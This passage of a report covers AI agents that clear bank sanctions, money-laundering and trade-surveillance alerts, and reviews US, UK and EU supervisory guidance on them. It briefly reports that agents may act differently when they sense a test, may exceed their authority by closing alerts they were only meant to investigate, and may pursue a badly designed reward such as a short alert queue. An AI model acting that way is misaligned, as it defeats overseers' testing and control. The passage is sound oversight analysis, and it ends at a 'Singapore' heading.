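Planted cases contain only the disguises that somebody thought of, and they can also contain errors. The faulty birth dates that made Huyut's models look safe were in planted cases. The problem had already appeared in the pilot, where two such cases gave the date rule a miss rate of 1.8% when it should have been zero, but Huyut did not investigate. An easy way to check the test itself is to run a simple rule that can't fail if the cases are made correctly.

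An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to make this less likely. A bank's planted test cases need equally realistic records.

### A second model that looks for faults

OpenSanctions uses two models to decide whether two watch-list records describe the same person and should be merged. The first makes the decision as an analyst would, and the second acts as a senior reviewer, looking for reasons not to trust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the first model chose to merge two records of Chinese politicians with the same name and birth month. The second flagged that one record listed the Ningxia delegation and the other listed Gansu's.

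OpenSanctions gives no error rates, and merging records is a different task from clearing alerts. Its reviewer looks for reasons to keep two records apart, whereas a reviewer of cleared sanctions alerts would have to look for reasons the customer might be the listed person.

The second review needs to be separate from the first. In the security test, two of the five designs had the agent review its own decision in the same conversation. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

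Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with separate roles. The first agent investigates and commits to a decision. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides whether to clear or escalate the alert, and requires stronger evidence to clear it. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

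The challenger and judge don't seem to be the reason the system missed so few attacks. The judge correctly overturned 31 of the first agent's decisions, but all 31 were innocent alerts that the first agent had wanted to escalate, not attacks it had wanted to clear. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system. So this experiment supports using a second model to reduce false positives, but it is weak evidence that a second model can catch wrong clearances.

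One miss in a second simulated network shows a likely reason. The first agent had searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and the challenger and judge accepted the incomplete evidence. The challenger could point out gaps but couldn't run searches itself. A bank could let the challenger run its own searches. It could also choose a challenger model from a different supplier, so that the two models are less likely to miss the same things.

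## What do US bank supervisors say about the model risk of agents?

Since April 2026, the main US guidance on models in banking has covered statistical models but not generative or agentic AI. Banks have to work out their own controls for whatever it leaves out. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing agents. Neither document is binding on banks, but they must still comply with the laws on money laundering and sanctions, whatever software they use.

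### The guidance before 2026

Model risk management is how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents the models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on it in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The FDIC, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that used statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The agencies expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, document each one and validate it by critically testing whether it performed as expected and where its limits lay. The people who validated a model were generally not supposed to be those who had built or used it. The bank was to review every model at least once a year, and its board and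 senior management were responsible for these practices.

Suppose a bank uses a statistical detector that scores each payment from 0 to 100 for how unusual it is, and raises an alert at 80. A validator might ask investigators to examine 200 payments that scored between 70 and 79. If 15 turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is probably too high.

Banks wanted to know how much of the 2011 model risk principles applied to systems that look for money laundering. In April 2021 the agencies responded in a joint statement, SR 21-8, that the principles could help a bank meet its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act but were not requirements. A simple report that flagged every cash transaction above a set amount generally did not count as a model. Whether or not a system counted as one, the agencies expected the bank to manage its risks soundly.

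Language models did not fit this scheme well. An agent that reviews an alert returns the word "clear" or "escalate" rather than a number, although the language model behind it calculates probabilities to produce that word. Banks could not get a definite answer on whether such a system counted as a model. Some validation teams were applying yearly review cycles to systems that changed far more often.

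### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced both documents with a single 12-page text. The OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
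| Banks | All, in proportion to their size | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally independent of developers and users | Any structure that gives a rigorous review |
| Board of directors | Responsible for the framework | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The definition now includes the word "complex" and explicitly excludes both spreadsheet arithmetic and deterministic software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

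The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for adverse consequences of any kind, including damage to a bank's reputation. The definition now covers only adverse *financial* consequences. This matters for compliance because a bank that misses a money launderer still collects fees from that customer, and may lose money only if somebody discovers the miss and imposes a penalty.

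The agencies expect ordinary risk management to be enough for a bank with less than $30 billion in assets, unless the bank has unusually many models, unusually complex ones, or business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

Above the threshold, the attention a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, measured for example by the size of the portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements. A money-laundering detector can therefore be material even if it covers only a small part of the business. Listing an immaterial model and watching for changes that would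 make it material may be enough.

The bank would validate the payment detector in three ways. It would assess conceptual soundness by examining the detector's design, including whether it makes sense to compare a new restaurant with restaurants that have been open for ten years. For outcomes analysis, it would compare the detector's scores with what investigators later found. Through ongoing monitoring, it would check whether the detector still works after a change such as the launch of instant payments. The bank would generally validate the detector before using it, but in an urgent case it could use the detector before validation if it limited that use or monitored the detector more closely.

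These principles also apply to models a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank should still learn what it can about the design and compare the model's output with real outcomes.

A bank that does none of this has not broken a rule, and SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act over violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for failing to validate its detector as SR 26-2 describes. But if the detector stops working and the bank then fails to file reports that the law requires, the examiner can act on the missing reports.

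### What does footnote 3 leave to the bank?

The agencies exclude agents from the guidance in footnote 3, and the only reason they give is that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not suggest that the models are low-risk. Under the guidance's test of purpose, an agent that clears sanctions alerts would be among a bank's riskier models, because the bank uses it to comply with the law.

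The supervisors then write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything outside the guidance. This applies to spreadsheets and fixed rules as well as to agents. The footnote sets no standard for those controls, so one bank might test its agent on 3,000 planted matches and another on 30, and both could say they had followed it.

At the end of the footnote, the agencies confirm that the principles do apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. They don't define those two words, and some systems are hard to place. In Allen and Hatfield's test, for instance, language models scored pairs of names from 0 to 100. The scores look like quantitative estimates, but they come from generative models, so on a plain reading they are out of scope. A bank could also have a language model turn customers' messages into lists of numbers,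 then train a logistic regression on them. The regression is in scope but the language model may not be, though anyone validating the regression would have to ask how good its inputs are.

### One pipeline, three treatments

Suppose a customer of the bank sends $8,000 to a company abroad. Three pieces of software deal with the payment in turn.

| Step | What it does | Under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
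| Fixed lookup | Stops the payment if the payee's name is identical to one on a sanctions list | Out of scope, as a deterministic rule |
| Statistical detector | Scores the payment against the customer's history and raises an alert if it is unusual | In scope |
| Language model | Reads the alert and the customer's file, then clears or escalates | Out of scope, as generative AI |

Most banks would also have a fuzzy search for names that nearly match, and it is less certain whether that search is in scope. A plain count of the edits between two names is arithmetic, so it is probably out of scope. A weighted score with limits tuned on past data is closer to a model. A search that uses embeddings relies on non-generative AI, which probably brings it into scope. This matters because the search can be the weakest part of the pipeline. In Huyut's sanctions test, the fuzzy search missed far more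 listed people than any of the language models did.

The fixed lookup can fail badly too. A review of statistical theory would not find a fault like the wrong setting at Starling. Other duties cover some of this risk. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have an independent audit function that tests their anti-money-laundering program, whether or not a component counts as a model.

Treating the three steps separately creates a problem because the output of one becomes the evidence for judging another. Suppose the detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real. Of the 1,000 alerts, 300 are about payments under $3,000, and 5 of those are real. The language model wrongly clears all 5. When the bank validates its detector, it finds 300 alerts about small payments in its records, none of them confirmed as real, so it seems sensible to stop flagging such payments. The validation would follow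 SR 26-2 correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it relies on decisions by a language model that nobody had to validate.

SR 26-2 recommends assessing risk in aggregate, including how models depend on one another. A bank could apply this to the whole pipeline by sending planted payments through all three steps. The guidance does not prevent such a test, but an examiner could not cite it to require one.

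### How much can an examiner still criticise?

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the two grounds for action that SR 26-2 preserves. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the rule also revises the framework for matters requiring attention, which are formal criticisms that a bank must address. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the rule directs examiners to focus on material financial risks. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule.

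This focus on material financial risk suits credit models better than compliance agents. If a credit model underestimates defaults, the loss appears in the bank's accounts, but a faulty compliance agent might cost the bank nothing for years. Metro Bank failed to monitor more than 46.5 million transactions because of one coding error, and the harm to the bank itself came mainly from the repair work and the fine. An examiner looking for material financial risk could reasonably have ranked that error below a modest problem in the loan book.

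The other ground, a violation of law, is therefore more important for agents that do compliance work. But the examiner may be able to show a violation only after the agent has missed something the bank was legally required to catch or report, and validation is meant to find the fault before that happens.

In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticisms of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The warning was mainly about cyberattacks, but the policies also apply when an examiner has doubts about a bank's own agent.

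### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

In May, the law firm Goodwin predicted that the OCC would issue guidance on AI governance, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC issued the guidance on 4 November with news release 2026-97 and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). It wrote the guidance for examiners, not banks.

Following Executive Order 14434, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework's title does not refer to machines smarter than people. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

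The framework partly covers what SR 26-2 left out. The OCC notes that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which makes the new document "more applicable" to generative or agentic models. The framework has sixteen components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. The table lists each component once, although the OCC also includes human controls under oversight and cybersecurity under resilience. The last column applies each pillar to an agent that clears sanctions alerts.

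| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which alerts may the agent clear? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it clears a real match? |
| Control | Human approval or monitoring; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | Could text in a customer's document change its decision? |
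| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is responsible for its misses? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Who reviews the alerts if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | How many planted matches has it missed? |

The main principle is that a bank's controls could be stricter when an agent's failure or misuse would have more serious consequences. The agent's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

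SR 26-2 sets its scope by type of technology and applies considerations of consequence only to the models within that scope, so the two documents can lead to different treatment of the same software. Huyut's proposed date check falls outside SR 26-2 because it is a fixed rule. But it could clear alerts without a person seeing them, including real matches if the bank's records contained placeholder birth dates. By the OCC's reasoning, such a rule deserves as much attention as a language model that can clear alerts in the same way.

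Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components, several of which are directly relevant to the failures that researchers have found in agents. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can use it, what data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Letting an agent make clearances that it previously only recommended would surely be a material change, even if the model stayed the same.

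Besides a human in the loop, the OCC describes a human *on* the loop, who actively monitors the agent without approving each output and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. That ability is hard to guarantee. For example, if an agent wrongly clears an alert on an instant payment, the money may be gone before anyone reads the agent's reasons. The person monitoring the agent could then only prevent later mistakes.

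Performance monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This distinction is right for compliance, where average accuracy is almost no guide to misses.

For more consequential uses, the framework suggests that a bank document and test how it would suspend an agent and carry on without it. Suppose a bank finds a fault and suspends an agent that handles 10,000 alerts a day. At 12 minutes each, the average He and colleagues gave for human experts, one day's alerts would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people working eight hours. A bank that has let most of its reviewers go could not suspend the agent without letting alerts pile up or payments stop.

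Some model risk principles may apply to agents, with changes for systems that give different answers to the same input or that a supplier updates continuously. In validation, nobody can examine the theory behind a language model's decision as they would a regression, but SR 26-2 already allows comparison with other models as a substitute in some cases. Huyut, for example, used a simple date rule as a benchmark. A bank could plant cases with known answers for outcomes analysis, and run them again after each update for ongoing monitoring.

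The framework does not require banks to do any of this. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says the document sets no expectations or enforceable standards, and that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. But Morrison Foerster points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider. A bank's compliance staff would be wise to review these questions before an examiner asks them.

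### Which tier for an agent that clears alerts?

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision passes from people to the system. Morrison Foerster also lists reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions among the relevant factors. The table applies the main factors to three jobs in sanctions screening.

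| | Gathers evidence | Recommends a decision | Clears alerts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result of a mistake | Reviewer works from an incomplete file | Reviewer may approve a wrong clearance | Payment may reach a sanctioned party |
| Can the bank reverse it? | Yes, before the decision | Yes, before approval | Often not, once the money has gone |
| Who decides? | Reviewer | Reviewer | Agent |
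| Human oversight | Every decision | Every decision | Escalated alerts and perhaps a sample |

An agent that clears sanctions alerts on live payments belongs in the highest tier by these factors, however a bank defines its tiers. One that clears money-laundering alerts might belong slightly lower, because those payments have usually gone through already, and if the bank rereads a sample and finds a mistake, it can reopen the alert and file a late report. FNBO's agents, which gather evidence for investigators, would rank lower still. The OCC supervises FNBO, a national bank, so OCC examiners could use the framework there.

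The agent's measured accuracy should not affect its tier. A low miss rate is a reason to trust an agent with the job, but it does not make each miss less serious. If good test results moved an agent to a lower tier, the bank would monitor it less and might not notice when a new version of the model did worse.

It is reasonable for a bank to put an agent in a lower tier because a person approves its clearances, if that person re-examines the evidence. A reviewer who approves 400 clearances in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, so in practice the agent makes much of the decision. The approval rate and the time per case are therefore relevant to the classification, along with the workflow diagram.

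### Agents from outside suppliers

Most of the agents that banks have described depend on another company's model. Deutsche Bank uses Google's Gemini, and Goldman Sachs is building its agents with Anthropic. The vendor section of SR 26-2 does not apply to these models because they are outside its scope. The agencies' guidance on third parties is more relevant, but it is about to change.

On 11 September 2026, the three bank agencies and the supervisor of credit unions proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. They want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches" and let each bank adapt its practices to its size and the nature of its relationship with the supplier. The bank would remain liable for what a supplier does when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management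 Guidance* (2026). Comments were due by 16 November, but the agencies extended the deadline shortly before then, according to the headline of the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in force until the agencies finish its replacement.

A bank can be liable for an agent without having access to the underlying model. FIS, for example, is building an anti-money-laundering agent with Anthropic. If a bank bought it, FIS would supply the agent and Anthropic the model behind it. The bank is unlikely to see the model's training data or learn exactly how a new version differs from the last. It can test the agent on its own past alerts, and it can ask for a contract that gives it notice of new versions and time to test them before the old one is withdrawn. A large bank is more likely to get those terms than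 a small one.

### State examiners and individual banks

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number. The very largest banks, though, are mostly national banks. The state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had just published a guide to inspecting AI, with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and a set of risk tiers.

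The guide could matter most for small banks. Many are well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, and those with state charters are outside the OCC's framework. They are also more likely to buy a finished agent than to build one, so if an examiner asks for test results, the supplier may be the only one that has them.

US supervisors keep examination findings confidential, so little is public about what examiners have asked particular banks about their agents in recent months. The state and OCC guides show what examiners may ask, but not how often they ask it or what happens when a bank has no good answer.

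American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* invites readers to imagine a regulator asking who is accountable for each AI agent in the bank's critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". A bank should be able to name that person today without further guidance, whether or not they would be legally liable if the agent missed something.

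### Useful flexibility or a gap?

The agencies present the April guidance as regulatory relief. The OCC (2026) described it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and base examinations on risk. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the change, saying the old guidance had created uncertainty and held back innovation. The OCC sees AI as both an opportunity and a danger, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics* (2026), which covers the regulator's spring risk report.

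There is a good argument for leaving agents out, at least for a time. The 2011 approach suited models that stayed the same between yearly reviews. If the agencies had written detailed tests for agents in April, banks might now be running tests designed for models they no longer use. The exclusion also lets a bank try an agent on a small, low-risk task without first building a full validation file.

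The American Banker article takes the opposite view, that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs agents. It argues that every existing function, from procurement and legal to internal audit, must revise its assumptions to account for machines that act without being asked. That may be right, but if responsibility is spread across so many departments, it could easily happen that none of them takes it on.

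The exclusion also gives banks an incentive to replace conventional models with language models. The guidance covers a logistic regression that a bank with over $30 billion in assets uses to detect market manipulation. If the bank switches to a language model, the guidance no longer applies, even though logistic regression did much better than any language model in the test by Luo and colleagues. The incentive is probably weak, since ignoring the guidance brings no criticism anyway, but it favors a rapidly changing technology, and rapid change is usually a reason to test more often.

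Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework, published about six weeks later, partly supports that view, since most of its components are familiar controls applied to a new kind of system.

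The gap seems real but narrower than it was in April, at least for national banks, whose examiners now have a list of sensible questions to ask. No federal supervisor has set a maximum miss rate for an agent or a minimum number of known cases on which a bank must test it. That is defensible for most uses of AI, because the right figure depends on the task. But it also means that a bank can decide for itself how much evidence it needs before letting an agent clear sanctions alerts without human review, and an examiner who disagrees may have to wait for a violation.

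In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. The November framework does not replace the request, because it comes from the OCC alone and contains no questions for banks. In a joint request, the agencies could ask each bank how many real cases it has tested its agents on and how many the agents missed. Banks have not disclosed these figures so far.

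## What do securities regulators and authorities outside the United States require?

No authority in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore or Hong Kong appears to have banned agents from clearing alerts on their own. The EU comes closest to a ban. Its market abuse standards already require some human analysis of suspicious trades, and from July 2027 its anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in some decisions about customers. Elsewhere, a firm mostly has to show that its use of an agent meets general duties that regulators wrote before such agents existed.

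### FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires them under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's own rules. Final responsibility stays with the broker. The rule does not prescribe a technology, so a broker can review trades with people, fixed rules, an agent or a mixture, as long as the whole system is reasonable for its business. FINRA has no equivalent of the footnote that excluded agents from the bank supervisors' model risk guidance.

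This requirement applies to the broker's system, not to each result. If a well-tested system misses the settlements employee's purchase of Birch shares, the broker has not necessarily broken the rule. A broker that lets an untested agent clear alerts may have broken it before the agent misses anything.

In June 2024, FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 24-09 to remind brokers that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other tool. FINRA's *GenAI*, the AI section of its 2026 oversight report, repeats this and says that if a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, its policies "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model". This suggestion probably has more force than "may" implies, because a broker that ignored its model's accuracy would find it hard to call the system reasonably designed. Still, the wording is weak for a system that might determine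 which insider trades a person sees.

The 2026 report came out on 9 December 2025 and was FINRA's first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary. Several of those risks apply to alert review. An agent may exceed its authority, for example by closing an alert when it was only supposed to collect evidence. Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. A badly designed reward may lead it to make harmful decisions, for example if a broker tuned it to keep the alert queue short.

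FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, track its actions and restrict its behavior, and "where" to have a human in the loop. It does not specify whether that person should approve every clearance, review a sample or see only escalated alerts.

Ruppert's post naming trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents as a type of AI agent followed on 27 January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The post doesn't create new requirements or reinterpret existing ones. Ruppert invited firms to tell FINRA about their agents and said the answers would inform future guidance.

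A broker may have to rewrite its procedures even without new requirements. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) interprets the 2026 report to mean that FINRA expects firms to tailor their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use. For example, procedures that say an analyst reviews every trade alert become inaccurate once an agent starts clearing some of the alerts.

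### What the 2027 report adds

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. In *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, Almazora (2026) writes that FINRA singled out AI agents as an emerging risk because they can act beyond their intended scope and compound errors that began as hallucinations. FINRA is particularly concerned about agents that complete tasks with little or no human validation.

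A quarter of FINRA's member firms told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure includes every kind of use, and the most common in the 2026 report was summarising documents and extracting information from them. The share of brokers whose agents clear alerts is therefore probably far smaller.

FINRA's suggested safeguards are more concrete than the previous year's. They include narrow access to systems, detailed logs of what the agent does, and clear authority to shut it down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

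This last safeguard is easy to apply to trade surveillance. The settlements employee has already bought his shares, so an agent that closes the alert changes only a record in the case system. But when a sanctions alert is holding up a payment, clearing the alert releases the money. An agent with no access to the payment system can still cause a payment if other software treats its "clear" as an instruction to pay. Similarly, an agent that can lift a block on an order for restricted shares can cause a trade. A broker that wants to follow the suggestion has to check what the agent's decisions trigger as well as what the agent itself is permitted to do.

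Under the 2027 report, surveillance also has to cover event contracts, which are yes-or-no instruments priced between $0 and $1. FINRA's chief concern is that employees could trade them on material non-public information. Some firms limit staff to contracts on nonfinancial events or require staff to disclose their accounts. A related product, the binary metric option, pays $1 if a company's reported figure, such as quarterly revenue, reaches a set level.

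A banker on the Alder deal who had seen Birch's unpublished revenue could buy one of these options without trading Birch's shares. An agent that matches staff trades with the watch list by share code would miss the purchase unless the bank had linked the option to Birch. Steve Brown of StarCompliance, which sells software for monitoring employees' conflicts of interest, told Almazora's publication that firms have to watch such products even if few people trade them.

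### What would a broker have to show?

Suppose an agent cleared the alert about the settlements employee in March, and a FINRA examiner asks about it in November. FINRA's rules require some of what the examiner might want to see, and FINRA only suggests the rest.

| | Required by rule | Suggested by FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Written and reasonably designed for the business | Cover the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy |
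| People | A registered principal responsible for reviewing messages | A human in the loop at chosen points, and someone with authority to shut the agent down |
| Testing | A yearly report to senior management on tests of supervisory procedures | Tests of what the model can and can't do |
| Records | Written evidence that the firm reviewed messages | Logs of prompts and outputs, and of which model version was in use |
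| Access | No rule specific to agents | No reach into trading, payment or account systems |

If the supplier replaced the model in June, rerunning the March alert in November tests a different agent. To explain the original decision, the broker therefore needs the model version, the instructions, the evidence the agent retrieved and its answer, all saved at the time.

Rule 3120 requires a broker to test its supervisory procedures every year and report the results to senior management. This test is the natural place for planted cases, but the rule doesn't set a number of cases or an acceptable miss rate. A broker could therefore test the agent on a handful of easy alerts and report that it "performed as expected".

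Reviewing messages is harder to hand over to an agent than reviewing trades. FINRA's provision, written with human delegates in mind, lets a registered principal delegate parts of the message review to people who are not registered, but the principal remains responsible for it. Brokers have long used keyword searches to choose which messages a person reads, so using an agent to choose them is not a big change. But an agent that reads a flagged message and closes the case does the delegate's job, and neither the 2026 report nor Ruppert's post settles whether the principal can rely on the agent without reading any of those messages.

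### The SEC

The SEC has no rule on AI in compliance checks. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. The rule would have had little to do with surveillance, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The SEC's older powers are broad enough to cover AI agents. Brokers' duty under Section 15(g) to prevent misuse of inside information applies whatever tools they use. The SEC penalised Morgan Stanley in 2006 for gaps in its watch-list surveillance without needing a rule on software.

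SEC examiners plan new reviews of brokers' anti-money-laundering work over the coming year, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). Their priorities also include threats from "super intelligence", a term the OCC also uses for AI. A broker that uses an agent for money-laundering alerts could face questions on either topic.

### The United Kingdom

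The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, takes almost the opposite approach to scope from the US bank supervisors and does not exclude generative or agentic AI. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, and the input and output can both be qualitative. A language model fits this definition because it calculates probabilities from text and returns a word such as "clear".

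The statement's five principles cover model identification and risk ranking, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which are mostly larger banks.

The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions. Of the three tools that handled the $8,000 payment (a fixed lookup, a statistical detector and a language model), the US model risk guidance covers only the detector. At a large UK bank, the framework covers both the detector and the language model, and might cover the lookup if its rules are complicated enough. One validation team could then test all three together, and would be more likely to notice that the language model's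 mistakes were distorting the evidence about the detector.

The PRA's SS1/23 doesn't forbid a bank from using an agent to clear alerts, but it would lead the bank to include the agent in its model inventory, rank it by how much harm its errors could do, and have someone independent of its developers test it. The PRA doesn't limit the share of genuine cases the agent may miss.

The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities in January 2026 for a "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use.

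When the UK left the EU, it kept the EU's detailed standards on market abuse, including the requirement for "an appropriate level of human analysis" in detecting suspicious trades. How this applies to an agent handling trade alerts is debatable, but it probably means that human analysis should start once there is an alert. The FCA has criticised firms whose human analysts closed alerts after looking only for an obvious link to inside information, and it would be odd to accept the same reasoning from software. A bank could argue that the agent is just one more filter, since ordinary software has always decided which trades a person looks at, and trades that set off no alert get no human analysis.

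### Customer decisions in the European Union

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions with automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

1. The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence.
2. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate.
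3. The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where this concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

The second condition covers decisions about whether to enter into a business relationship, carry out a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer, or increase or reduce the checks on a customer. It doesn't mention alerts, so whether an agent may clear an alert alone depends on whether doing so leads to one of these decisions.

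Suppose Alder applies to become a customer and one of its owners has the same name as a sanctioned person. An agent clears the alert, the file goes forward without it, and an employee approves the new account. A person intervened in the decision to take on Alder, but they never saw the name match, which was the one fact that made the decision difficult. It is hard to see how they could have ensured that the decision was accurate. A cautious bank would show the employee every alert the agent had cleared, with the agent's reasons, or have a person clear such alerts instead.

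Suppose Alder has been a customer for three years, and the agent clears an alert about an unusual payment. The bank is neither taking on a customer nor changing its checks, but the article also applies to maintaining a relationship. It is unclear whether that covers any decision to keep a customer or only a refusal to keep one. If it covers only a refusal, the agent can clear the alert by itself. If it covers any decision, each clearance might count as a decision to keep Alder, which would make automated review of payments almost impossible for a large bank. For that reason the narrower reading seems more likely, but a bank would be taking a risk by relying on it before the authorities or a court had confirmed it.

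The first condition could restrict agents more than it seems to. A bank gathers data for other purposes, such as marketing. An agent with general access to the bank's files might use a customer's browsing history when deciding on an alert, and the bank would have to show that this data came from customer due diligence. Limiting the agent's access is easier than proving afterwards which data affected its answer.

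"Meaningful" has no numerical definition either. One-click approval of hundreds of clearances a day would probably not qualify.

The regulation also lists decisions that a bank may not outsource, including whether to take on a customer. If a supplier runs the agent on its own systems and the bank's staff accept every result it returns, a supervisor might ask whether the bank has in effect outsourced the decision.

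The market abuse standards, not Article 76(5), apply to trade surveillance. The UK's money-laundering regulations have no equivalent to Article 76(5), so a bank in London and its branch in Frankfurt may have to treat the same customer alert differently.

### Which compliance tools are high-risk under the AI Act?

Few of the AI systems used for these compliance checks probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not name transaction monitoring, sanctions screening or market surveillance. It includes tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also leaves out biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a check that compares a new customer's face with their passport.

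Surveillance of a bank's own staff is hard to classify under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. An agent that reads traders' messages for signs of insider dealing monitors behavior, but its purpose is to detect crime, not to manage staff. A bank could reasonably argue either way, though the argument for high-risk status is stronger if the results influence bonuses or dismissals. The Act requires a bank using a high-risk system to assign people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the workers affected.

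Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A bank therefore may not have an agent listen for stress in a trader's voice to decide which calls deserve an alert, though it may search transcripts of the calls for suspicious words.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Banks should plan from the amended timetable rather than the dates in older summaries.

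### Singapore

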